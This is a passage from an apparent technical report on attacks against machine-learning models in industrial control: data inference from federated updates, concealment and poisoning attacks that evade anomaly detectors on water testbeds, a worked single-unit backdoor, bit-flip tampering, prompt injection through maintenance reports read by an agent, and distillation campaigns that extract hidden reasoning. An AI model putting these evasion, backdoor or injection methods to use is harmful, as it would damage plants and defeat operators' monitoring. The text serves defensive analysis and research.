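*Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2015 attack by Ateniese and colleagues, which compared the models' parameters and so needed white-box access. This comparison is harder for neural networks, because the hidden units of the same network can be listed in any order. In 2018, Ganju and colleagues addressed this by sorting the units before comparing them. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues instead compared the models' outputs on a fixed set of queries,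 which requires only black-box access. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks that reconstruct data, notes that training many shadow models takes a lot of computation. For a network with 449 parameters, it would take very little.

An accurate model inevitably reveals some properties of its training data. If a supplier fits a logistic-regression fault detector in the standard way, the detector's average predicted probability over the training records equals the share of those records that were faults. Someone with similar readings could therefore estimate the fault rate by averaging the detector's predicted probabilities, and the supplier couldn't hide the rate without making those probabilities inaccurate.

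Other properties have no obvious connection with the model's task. In an example from *Lessons Learned* (2022), critical-infrastructure networks jointly train a model to detect anomalies, and an attacker might infer what types of computer the networks contain.

### How one shared model connects competitors

If a supplier trains one dryer model on data from ten customers, each customer can query a model trained partly on the other nine's data. The customers may also supply data for the next version. *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) studies an attacker who supplies part of the training set, and *SoK* reports that a small amount of manipulated data can make property inference more effective. A competitor that buys the same product is well placed to try this, whereas an outsider would have to break in.

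A model can expose training data without any attack. *Algorithms that Remember* points out that a support vector machine, a common kind of classifier, needs some of its training records to work. If a supplier installs one on a plant's server, the model file may contain rows from another customer's process. Ezzeddine warns that counterfactual explanations can also expose training records if the service returns real examples instead of invented ones.

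### Training together without pooling the data

Federated learning is meant to let several factories train one model while each keeps its records on site. A central server, often the supplier's, sends out the current model. Each factory calculates how its data would change the parameters and returns that update, and the server combines the updates into a new version. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty-Based Client Clustering for Fleet-Wide Fault Diagnosis* (2023) explains that operators want more accurate fault diagnosis than they can achieve alone, without sharing their data.

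Simple division can recover the data from the updates. Suppose a factory calculates an update from one dryer record containing twelve readings. For any active hidden unit, the change to the moisture weight equals the change to the bias times the moisture reading. If the bias changes by 0.5 and the moisture weight by 6, the moisture reading is 6 divided by 0.5, or 12. Dividing the changes to the other weights by the change to the bias gives the other eleven readings.

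With two records in the update, the server receives only sums. If the second record has a moisture of 8 and a g of 0.3, the division gives (6 + 2.4) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 10.5, which matches neither reading. But if one of the 32 units is active for only one of the two records, the server can still recover that record exactly from that unit.

Meijer and colleagues tested such attacks on three sets of electricity data and one of air-quality data. The attacker was a server that followed the rules but studied each update, and it knew the model and all the training settings. Each record held past values and the later values the model had to predict. An existing attack rebuilt the electricity data almost perfectly when an update came from one record and the model was a simple fully connected network, like the dryer's. On a more complex network, the best existing attack rebuilt the past values with an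 error of 0.158, where 0 is perfect, and the new attack reduced this to about 0.09.

Combining more records in each update gave much better protection. A simpler version of the new attack had an error of 0.081 with one record, 0.471 with two and 0.554 with four. Factories would normally combine many more than four; Johansson and colleagues trained their forecasting models on 1,024 records at a time. The single-record result is therefore close to a worst case, but it is the clearest example here of an attack that recovers actual training data.

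Other factories usually see only the combined model, which hides each factory's update less well when there are few participants. With two factories and a simple average, either one can subtract its own contribution to obtain the other's update, if it knows the settings. With ten, it can obtain only the sum of the other nine updates, which may still be enough for property inference. *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (2024) describes a participant that calculates sample updates from data with and without some property, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and applies it to the updates it observes.

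### Defences and the accuracy they cost

Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the result. Formally, for two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results of the training method M,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If we ignore δ, an ε of 0.1 means that changing one record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With an ε of 3.7, the same change can make a result up to about 40 times as likely.

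*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026) measures how privacy protection affects the performance of a single fault classifier that a manufacturer trains across its clients' sites. On simulated pump data from four clients, the strictest privacy setting added so much noise that every private method performed poorly. With less noise, the paper's own method performed almost as well as the version without privacy protection.

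They also tested five small public datasets, none of them industrial, with a total ε of about 3.7. They measured performance by macro-F1, an average over the categories in which 1 is perfect. Adding privacy protection lowered it from 0.981 to 0.733 on seed measurements and from 0.919 to 0.505 on skin-disease data, where a rival private method scored 0.599. These losses are large for a fairly weak guarantee, but each client had only a few dozen records. The noise needed to hide one record shrinks as a client's dataset grows, so the loss should be much smaller for a dryer with three million records a year.

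Hiding one dryer record achieves very little, since its neighbours are almost identical and thousands of records reflect the same recipe. For a group of 1,000 records, ε is 1,000 times larger, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Hernandez and colleagues mention high failure rates as something a client might want to keep secret, but their guarantee covers individual records, whereas a failure rate depends on many. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) likewise warns that differential privacy may not stop leaks of dataset-wide properties. A supplier could add enough noise to hide a whole customer's contribution, but with only ten customers, that would probably ruin the model.

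Yang and colleagues defend specifically against property inference by repeatedly retraining the model to defeat a simulated attacker, which adapts to each new version. They report better protection than earlier defences while keeping the model useful. This could work for a property that the model doesn't need, such as which site a record came from, but removing information about the fault rate from a fault detector would make it less accurate.

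Data minimisation means giving the supplier less data. A plant can hide its shifts and order sizes by removing product names and exact times, which the dryer network doesn't use, without losing accuracy. But it has to keep the moisture readings and temperatures, which reveal the most. Forecasting models should also predict no further ahead than the plant needs, because Johansson and colleagues found that longer forecasts generally made individual training records easier to recognise.

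Training a separate model for each customer stops competitors from learning about each other's data through a shared model, provided the supplier also keeps their data apart, which a contract can require. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. In *Personalized Federated Learning for Multi-task Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery* (2022), models trained on a single machine diagnosed faults less accurately than a system that shared some layers among all the machines and others only among similar ones. Grouping similar machines is awkward commercially, since the most similar plants are often direct competitors. The dryer's owner probably has enough routine data to train a 449-parameter controller without other plants' data, but would gain much more from sharing data on rare faults, which may occur only once in several years at a single plant.

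## Testbed experiments: making a model misdirect a process

Tampering with a model can directly cause physical damage because it changes what the model does. Most of the industrial experiments use data from water testbeds and target models that monitor a process for signs of trouble, not models that control it.

### The testbed and its data

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute. It has six stages, including ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis, and a PLC runs each one. Engineers from Singapore's national water agency helped design it, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021). A related testbed, WADI, distributes water to consumer tanks.

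Researchers ran SWaT for eleven days and recorded 51 sensor and actuator values every second. The plant ran normally for seven days, and they carried out 36 attacks during the other four. In one attack, they raised the reported level of a tank by 1 mm every second to make the PLC drain the tank, which could damage a pump.

That attack did not involve an AI model. False readings can misdirect an ordinary PLC. The AI model in these studies is an anomaly detector, meant to catch false readings and alert the operators. An attacker who evades it gains time for the real attack to work.

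Recorded data suits research on detectors because a detector doesn't affect the water level. Anyone can run one on the SWaT recordings and count its alarms. A controller's output changes the next reading, so testing one requires a working plant or a realistic simulation, and a successful attack might break a real plant. Vendors also already sell machine-learning detectors for industrial systems, as Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*.

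### How a detector recognises false readings

A reconstruction-based detector learns only from normal operation. It takes in a set of readings, compresses or otherwise transforms them, and tries to reproduce them. It does this well for readings like those it trained on and badly for others. If dᵢ is the gap between the i-th reading and its reconstruction, the average error over n readings is

(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / n

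and the detector raises an alarm when this passes a threshold. One widely used design sets the threshold at a level that 99.5% of the training errors stay below. It also averages the error over a short period, so that a brief spike doesn't set off the alarm.

Suppose a detector at the dryer has learned that exhaust humidity is always twice the moisture. An attacker holds the reported moisture at 10 while the true humidity rises to 28. Both values may be normal on their own, but the closest pair that fits the learned pattern is 13.2 and 26.4. The errors are 3.2 and 1.6, and the average of their squares is 6.4. This is above the detector's threshold of 1, so it raises an alarm. If the attacker reports a moisture of 14 instead, the error is zero.

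### Hiding an attack with only some of the sensors

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tested how much controlling only part of a plant limits an attacker. It used WADI data with 82 readings and a simulated water network with 43.

One attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could freely test false readings on it. Another knew only the general type of detector and trained a separate model on normal plant data to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. A third replayed old readings. The table gives recall, the share of attack time that the detector flagged.

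| Attacker | Simulated network | WADI data |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay, all sensors | 0% | 7% |
| Full knowledge, all sensors | 14% | 7% |
| No knowledge of the detector, all sensors | 14% | 31% |
| Replay, one PLC's sensors | 36% | 64% |
| Full knowledge, one PLC's sensors | 34% | 12% |
| No knowledge of the detector, one PLC's sensors | 34% | 36% |
| As above, but unable to see the other sensors | 39% | 45% |

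Limiting the attacker to one PLC helped the detector in most cases, but not enough to rely on. On WADI, the attacker with full knowledge cut recall to 12% by altering only four of the 82 readings.

Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings, because old values from some sensors clash with current values from the rest. Their results are mixed. In the simulated network, recall rose above 60% when they replayed certain sets of sensors, but fell to 36% when they replayed one PLC's sensors. On WADI, replaying as few as three well-chosen readings helped the attacker.

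They also ran a live test on the WADI testbed, where they manipulated actuators in five ways for between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five when they didn't try to hide the manipulation, and none when they hid it with either of their two new methods. This is good evidence that concealment can work fast enough for a running process, since the method that needed no knowledge of the detector took about five milliseconds per set of readings. But the attacker in this test could alter every reading, so the test doesn't confirm the results for a single PLC.

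On SWaT, Zizzo and colleagues tested a different kind of detector, which predicts the next reading from earlier ones. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and an accurate model of how the plant would behave. To hide the attacks, the attacker had to falsify an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, or 3.74 of 26 sensors and actuators when the detector monitored both. Altering one flow sensor was enough to hide one of the attacks.

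Both studies assume that the attacker can send one set of readings to the PLC and another to the detector. Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the two received the same data, so the false readings had to make the PLC cause harm while looking normal to the detector. Even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states, its researchers found no effective attack. An intruder who has tampered with the dryer's humidity sensor itself would face this harder problem, while one who controls the network between the PLC and the detector would not.

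Erba and colleagues say that authenticating every sensor's signal would eventually prevent the attack at the process level, but would impair normal operation. Authentication would not help if the intruder had taken over the computer that runs the detector.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Processes drift, so engineers retrain detectors on recent data. An attacker can exploit this by falsifying readings gradually. If the dryer's detector tolerates a moisture error of 0.5 points and is retrained every week, the attacker could shift the reading by 0.4 points a week. If each retraining fully absorbed the latest shift, the reading would be four points wrong after ten weeks. But the detector must still accept genuine readings, or its false alarms will alert the operators.

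Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to hide ten of the SWaT attacks in this way. Their attacker could falsify one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. The PLC and the detector received the same false values, and the detector retrained only on data that had not triggered an alarm.

None of the ten attacks could be hidden at full size, but four could after the researchers made the false readings less extreme. Adding two related signals to the detector was enough to stop three of these. Halving the alarm threshold was enough to stop the fourth, which was so small that the detector had missed it even without any poisoning.

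A follow-up by the same two researchers and a colleague, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), suggests the opposite. They again assumed an attacker with full knowledge and control of one sensor. They tried seven of the ten attacks and hid all of them from a detector that examined two time steps at a time. When it examined 10 to 30 steps, they could still hide six, although one attack needed up to 39 batches of false data.

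The way the later study reproduced the attacks probably explains much of this difference. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones behind them, so the later study applied similar changes to stretches of normal data. The original attacks often pushed a sensor far outside its usual range, in one case to 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. None of the simulated changes was larger than the width of the normal range. The number of signals can't be the whole explanation, because for two of the attacks both studies tested a detector with the same four signals and got opposite results.

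The risk therefore depends on how extreme the false reading has to be. An attacker who wants the dryer two degrees too hot needs a modest change, which is closer to the conditions in which poisoning worked. Neither study tried such an attack on the physical testbed, where the plant's own drift might reverse the effect. In many of the tests on artificial signals, the attacker also needed more false data than the original training set contained, which would give operators time to notice.

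Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences:

- Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder and sometimes impossible. They estimate that the threshold could fall to a quarter of its default without causing false alarms on SWaT.
- Examining longer stretches of data also helped. The cost was a small drop in F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
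- Running two detectors side by side, one for short sequences and one for long, raised the number of batches needed for the largest attack to 62. Each detector alone had needed eight or fewer. They tested this only on artificial signals.

### Noise, fixed rules and a second line of defence

Jia and colleagues attacked detectors for SWaT and WADI by adding calculated noise to the recorded data. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. SWaT also has a rule checker, which compares readings with 23 fixed rules. One rule requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds if the first tank's level falls to 500 mm. The attacker didn't know the rules but could learn whether a set of readings passed.

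Adding 1% noise to the sensor readings reduced the SWaT detector's accuracy from 89.40% to 52.38%. With 10% noise and false actuator states, accuracy fell to 28.84%. On WADI, the stronger attack reduced accuracy from 71.36% to 32.23%.

The stronger attack was less effective at hiding attacks than these figures suggest. The SWaT detector still flagged 84% of the attack records, down from 86% before. Its accuracy collapsed because it also raised alarms during normal operation, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. The 1% noise hid far more attack records, cutting the share flagged to 53%. False alarms on this scale are still useful to an attacker, even though they don't conceal the attack, because operators may start to ignore the detector or switch it off.

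The rule checker caught 88.12% of the records altered by the strongest attack. The researchers then searched for combinations of actuator states that would pass the rules. The resulting data got past the checker and held the detector's accuracy at 39.56%. Simple rules were an effective defence until the attacker prepared for them. One rule accounted for 71.28% of the detections and seven were never broken, so the number of rules is a poor measure of the protection they give.

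<br>

Another defence is to train a model on examples of the attack. Erba and colleagues argue that this can't work for a detector that learns only from normal data. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate classifiers to recognise altered data. On SWaT, these were about 99% accurate when the noise was the same as in training. But a classifier trained on 10% sensor noise did no better than chance at recognising 1% noise.

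They conclude that attacks are hard to defend against without advance information about them. But a random forest trained on the subtlest attack, 1% sensor noise, recognised all four noise patterns with at least 99% accuracy on both testbeds. All four patterns came from the same attack method, though, so a different method might still go undetected.

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach, making 112,480 altered samples with a method that requires full knowledge of the model under attack. They report that such samples significantly reduced detection. They then trained new classifiers on a mix of the altered samples and normal SWaT data, and these classifiers achieved 95% accuracy on the recorded attacks.

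That result is weaker than it looks. Only 53,900 of the 449,919 test records were anomalous, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 88% accurate. A detector with 95% accuracy could still miss about two-fifths of the attack records. Mustafa and colleagues say they did not use the original attack records in training, but they made the training samples by slightly altering records from that same dataset, so the samples closely resembled the attacks in the test. It is unclear how well the classifiers would detect a new kind of attack.

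### How much a copied model helps

An attacker can test false readings on a copy of a plant's detector without risking setting off the plant's alarm. This matters for attacks like the adaptation to SWaT's rules, which relied on learning whether each attempt would pass.

The table of recall figures gives a rough idea of how much a copy of the detector would help an attacker. An exact copy would provide the knowledge that the best-informed attacker had. On the WADI data, that attacker reduced recall by 24 percentage points more than the attacker with no knowledge of the detector, both with all the sensors and with only one PLC's. In the simulated network, the two did equally well. An attacker with an approximate copy would probably fall between them, but none of these studies measured this. The figures aren't a strict limit, because each attacker used a particular method and a better one may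 have been available.

The attacker with no knowledge of the detector still had a record of normal operation. With only 5% of the WADI data, or about 16 hours, it reduced the detector's recall to 24%. The same false readings also worked against two other types of detector in the simulated network. For this purpose, a stolen database of readings may be nearly as useful as a stolen detector, and a plant that protects only the model is still open to this attack.

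Attackers in other fields have used copies successfully. Erba and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues, who built a substitute for an image classifier and used it to make misleading images. The nearest industrial case is a 2017 study by Feng and colleagues. As Kravchik and colleagues describe it, the attack learned to imitate an unknown detector while generating false measurements that the detector would miss.

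An inaccurate copy of a controller can lead an intruder to push the process in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, the dryer network calculates 100 + 3 × moisture − humidity, but the plant's records fit 100 + 0.5 × humidity equally well. At a moisture of 10 and a humidity of 20, both formulas give 110 degrees. Suppose an intruder who can falsify the humidity reading wants 112. Using a copy based on the second formula, the intruder would report a humidity of 24, but the real network would then output 106. The dryer would run four degrees too cool instead of two degrees too hot. With an exact copy, the intruder would know to report 18.

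This kind of mistake is likely whenever someone uses a copy trained on normal records to plan an attack on one sensor. An intruder with no copy could change the humidity slightly and watch what the dryer does. That would reveal the right direction, but somebody might notice the change.

### Controllers and language-model agents

None of these six studies attacked a model that controls equipment, and none measured damage caused by deceiving a model. Jia and colleagues leave open whether their attack could make a plant break down. In the live WADI test, the researchers disturbed the process by manipulating the actuators directly, and reported the missing alarms as their result.

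We can't infer the risk for a controller from a detector's recall. A detector's failure has no effect unless somebody also attacks the process, but a false humidity reading moves the dryer network's setpoint within ten seconds in closed-loop use. Hotter air then dries the powder, the exhaust humidity changes, and the network adjusts its next setpoint using whichever readings are still genuine. This may cancel part of the attack or make it worse. To predict which, the attacker needs a model of the dryer as well as a copy of the network.

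An attacker can also misdirect a language-model agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Suppose a plant lets an agent read maintenance reports and change the dryer's setpoints. A contractor's report might contain an instruction to raise the temperature by ten degrees. The attacker would only need to get this instruction into a document the agent will open, and would not need access to a sensor or a copy of the model. The same instruction would not affect the dryer network, which takes only numbers as input.

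The water experiments don't show how often such an attack would succeed. A useful test would connect an agent to a real PLC and record both the agent's commands and the temperature, because the PLC may reject or limit a command. The commands alone would show whether the agent obeyed the hidden instruction, but not whether the powder burned.

### Tampering with the model itself

An attacker can also change the model instead of the readings. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular input, planted during training or added to the finished file. The poisoning experiments had a related aim. They used the plant's data to train a detector to accept one planned attack but otherwise work normally. A dishonest employee at the supplier could instead edit the parameters directly.

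In the dryer network, one hidden unit would be enough. Suppose the unit calculates

z = humidity − 4 × moisture − 10

and that humidity is twice the moisture in normal operation. Then z equals −2 × moisture − 10, which is always negative, so the unit outputs zero and the setpoint is correct. If someone falsifies the sensors to show a moisture of 5 and a humidity of 40, z becomes 10. With an output weight of 3, the unit adds 30 degrees.

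The plant could check this network against years of its own records and find nothing wrong. A copy trained on those records would not contain the backdoor, because the unit never affected a recorded setpoint. Comparing the copy with the original on unusual readings might expose the backdoor, but two models without backdoors can also disagree on those readings. Because the network has only 32 hidden units, an engineer who has the file could examine each one, which would not be feasible for a language model with billions of parameters.

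An altered file can reach the plant through a break-in or a supplier's update. A digital signature reveals whether someone changed the file after the supplier signed it, but it doesn't protect against earlier changes or a model that the supplier trained on poisoned data.

Memory faults, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, change a model that was correct when the device loaded it. The effect depends on which bit flips. For example, if a weight of 0.5, stored in the usual four-byte format, multiplies a moisture reading of 10, flipping the last bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably produce an absurd setpoint that a range check could easily catch. Flipping the sign bit makes the weight −0.5, so it contributes −5 to the unit's sum instead of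 5, and the resulting setpoint could be wrong but believable.

The network's 449 parameters contain 14,368 bits, and someone with the original file could calculate which bit flips would shift the setpoint by a chosen amount. A network recovered through queries is less useful for this, even if it gives the same output for every input. Its units may be in a different order and have different scales, so it doesn't show where the vulnerable bit is in the device's memory. If the weights are 8-bit integers, a single flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, which prevents extremely large values but still allows plausible errors.

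Concealment was the only attack in this section tested live on an industrial testbed. The poisoning and noise experiments used recorded or simulated data, and none of the six studies tested backdoors, altered model files or memory faults. Forescout's researchers ran their own code on a WAGO controller, which is indirect evidence that an intruder could replace a model stored in a PLC. An intruder with that much control could cause harm without touching the model, so altering it would mainly appeal to one who wanted the damage to look like a fault in the supplier's product.

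## Incident reports: what has happened to deployed models

The largest copying campaigns that suppliers have reported targeted language models running in the suppliers' own clouds. These suppliers can see every request, so they can notice copying much more easily than a plant that runs a model on its own server.

### Copying campaigns against language models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all complained of unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, much as someone could train a copy of the dryer network on its setpoints. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

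Google reported that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of an even bigger campaign, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

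The table also includes two later allegations, one about traffic that Moonshot relayed to Claude and one about a campaign against OpenAI in July. The averages are the reported traffic divided by the number of accounts.

| Model queried | Whom the supplier blames | Reported traffic | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Unknown |
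| Claude (February report) | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Claude (22 April to 5 June) | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Claude (ten days, September report) | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 relayed requests | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI's models (24 and 25 July) | People associated with Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 requests | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

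These averages are low compared with the dryer's 670 requests in less than two hours. A per-account limit loose enough for a working controller would therefore hardly have slowed most of these campaigns. Anthropic describes one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as huge volumes of similar prompts targeting the same narrow skill.

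An industrial supplier would struggle to use those signs because the dryer legitimately sends three million nearly identical requests a year, about a fifth of the total in Anthropic's February report. But a company that sells dryer controllers probably knows its customers, and signing up thousands of fake factories would be difficult.

The July campaign against OpenAI specifically targeted hidden reasoning, the record some language models write as they work through a task before answering. This reasoning is better training material than the answer alone. OpenAI sends the record to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

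OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. It later linked similar prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and said it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that the 16,000 requests were attempts and that OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

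### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic's grounds for its February accusations included IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic said some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are specific enough to be disproved, which makes them more credible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records with them.

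OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether one group was responsible for all of it. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

The evidence that the method could work is stronger. In early July, independent researchers tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and recovered hidden reasoning by a related method. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses they reported to it. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks. Their work shows that the weakness existed, but it is not evidence of who exploited it.

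Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. That denial came two months before OpenAI's accusation and concerned one model, so it does not address the claim about hidden reasoning. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the wider US allegations on 9 September. The ministry said that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also threatened countermeasures if the US used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

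Anthropic agrees with the ministry that distillation is a common and legitimate technique. They disagree about whether these companies used fake accounts to distil a model whose owner had forbidden it. The ministry's general defence of the technique does not settle that factual question.

The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic, for example, used its February findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The US government has made similar accusations, including in a White House memo described in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. But the government may have relied partly on the same companies' logs, in which case its accusations add less support than independent evidence would.

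Anthropic's September allegation also raises a problem for anyone who buys AI from a supplier. If Moonshot did pass its customers' requests to Claude, those customers' data went to a company they had not chosen, and their service depended on accounts that Anthropic could close at any moment. The dryer's owner would have the same problem, since nobody can tell from a setpoint whether the supplier calculated it or sent the readings to another company.

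### What the copiers obtained

The suppliers say the campaigns copied capabilities such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning. None claims that anyone recovered a model's weights. A company that distils Claude trains its own model, which has a different design and parameters, to perform better on particular tasks. The result is an approximate copy, built for accuracy on those tasks rather than fidelity to Claude's outputs.

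A headline about someone "extracting" Claude is therefore not evidence that an outsider can recover a model's parameters through a cloud service. This lack of evidence doesn't make the dryer network any safer, because it is much smaller and simpler than Claude.

The number of exchanges in a campaign is also a poor measure of what the copier gained. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax, but MiniMax did not necessarily learn proportionally more. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training, and even a grade of a few words can be useful for this. Some of the counted exchanges may also have been unrelated to copying, because the resellers mixed in other customers' requests.

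Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models, so outsiders have to judge from the timing of releases and similarities in behaviour.

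According to The Decoder, John Hultquist, a security head at Google, warned that smaller companies running their own models face the same risk, particularly if they trained those models on sensitive business data. A supplier of dryer controllers fits that description. The warning is plausible, because a small model takes fewer queries to copy and its owner has fewer people watching for copying, but he did not report an attack on such a company.

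### Anthropic's figures for its defences

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic measured this in reasoning tokens, the word fragments that make up Claude's hidden reasoning, and said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before. That range allows a tenfold difference in what distillers still get. If they had been taking a million tokens a day, a 90% cut would leave them 100,000 and a 99% cut would leave them 10,000.

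The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic limited how reasoning records can move between accounts and trained classifiers to recognise and block attempts to extract them. The company also banned or capped persistent abusers and began charging for some blocked requests. It banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began.

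The figures are Anthropic's measurements on its own platform, not an independent audit, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes. A company can only count the extraction it detects, so the count would fall whether the copiers gave up or found a method that the classifiers missed. The count also leaves out copiers who train on Claude's final answers or have moved to another provider. Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

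An outside evaluator could partly settle this by secretly running extraction attempts against the old and new defences and comparing how much each let through. This would show how well the defences block known methods, but real copiers would keep inventing new ones.

Tom's Hardware reports that some copiers avoid the supplier by buying logs of conversations that legitimate customers had with American models. The supplier sees only ordinary use, as it does when someone copies a model from a plant's records.

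The defences led Anthropic, by its own account, to turn away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and some developers had to change their software. It puts the rate of false positives (legitimate requests that are blocked) at below 0.1%. That is low for a chatbot, whose user can rephrase a question, but at the dryer a rate of 0.1% would mean eight or nine missing setpoints a day, and several in a row could spoil a batch.

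Hiding the reasoning would not help the dryer's supplier. Anthropic can withhold Claude's reasoning, the most valuable training material, because customers can use an answer without seeing how the model reached it. The dryer network outputs only the setpoint, which is what a copier wants, and the supplier can't withhold it because the plant has paid for it.

### Intrusions into control systems

A US advisory on Siemens S7 controllers gives the clearest picture here of what intruders do inside control systems. CISA, the FBI and other agencies published it on 19 August 2026 and said the risk extended to manufacturing, energy, water, and food and agriculture, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The attackers used legitimate scanning services to find PLCs that were reachable from the internet or poorly separated from other networks, then ran AI-generated scripts to exploit them. They also used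 AI to help build tools that imitated ordinary monitoring software, so that security staff would be less likely to notice them.

The attackers in these intrusions used AI to target conventional controllers. If the dryer's PLC were attacked this way, the neural network could keep producing correct setpoints without the PLC applying them. Engineers who checked the model's file or compared its outputs with old records would find nothing wrong.

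These attackers could read a PLC's memory, so they could probably have copied a small model stored there. The agencies paid particular attention to outside service companies and system integrators with remote access to PLCs, because the owner may not realise that this access exposes the equipment. An AI supplier with a maintenance connection would create the same risk.

None of these accounts describes anyone extracting or altering an AI model in a working control system. One possible reason is that such attacks are rare. Only a minority of plants seem to have AI that can write to their controls, and an intruder who can already reprogram a PLC has little need to tamper with a model.

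Poor records could also hide attacks. An employee who copies a model file or trains a copy on the plant's database may leave no sign that anyone would think to look for. Tampering that makes the dryer two degrees too hot could look like a worn burner or ordinary drift. To recognise it, the plant would need a trusted copy of the model file and a log of the readings the model received, and somebody would have to check them.

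The third possibility is that companies keep thefts secret. A plant that discovered a theft might keep quiet to avoid worrying its customers, and its supplier might not want competitors to know that a copy existed. The AI companies had a reason to publish, since they wanted governments and other companies to act, but even OpenAI withheld most of its evidence.

The lack of reports is better evidence that sabotage is rare than that copying is rare. Sabotage that ruins equipment usually prompts an investigation, even if the investigators don't think to examine the model, while copying leaves the plant running normally. If each theft had only a 2% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of 50 thefts had become public.

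## How firms assess whether a model can be copied

A firm can learn more about how hard its model is to copy by trying to copy it under controlled conditions, but few firms seem to do so. A lack of known thefts doesn't show that the model is hard to copy.

### What practitioners report

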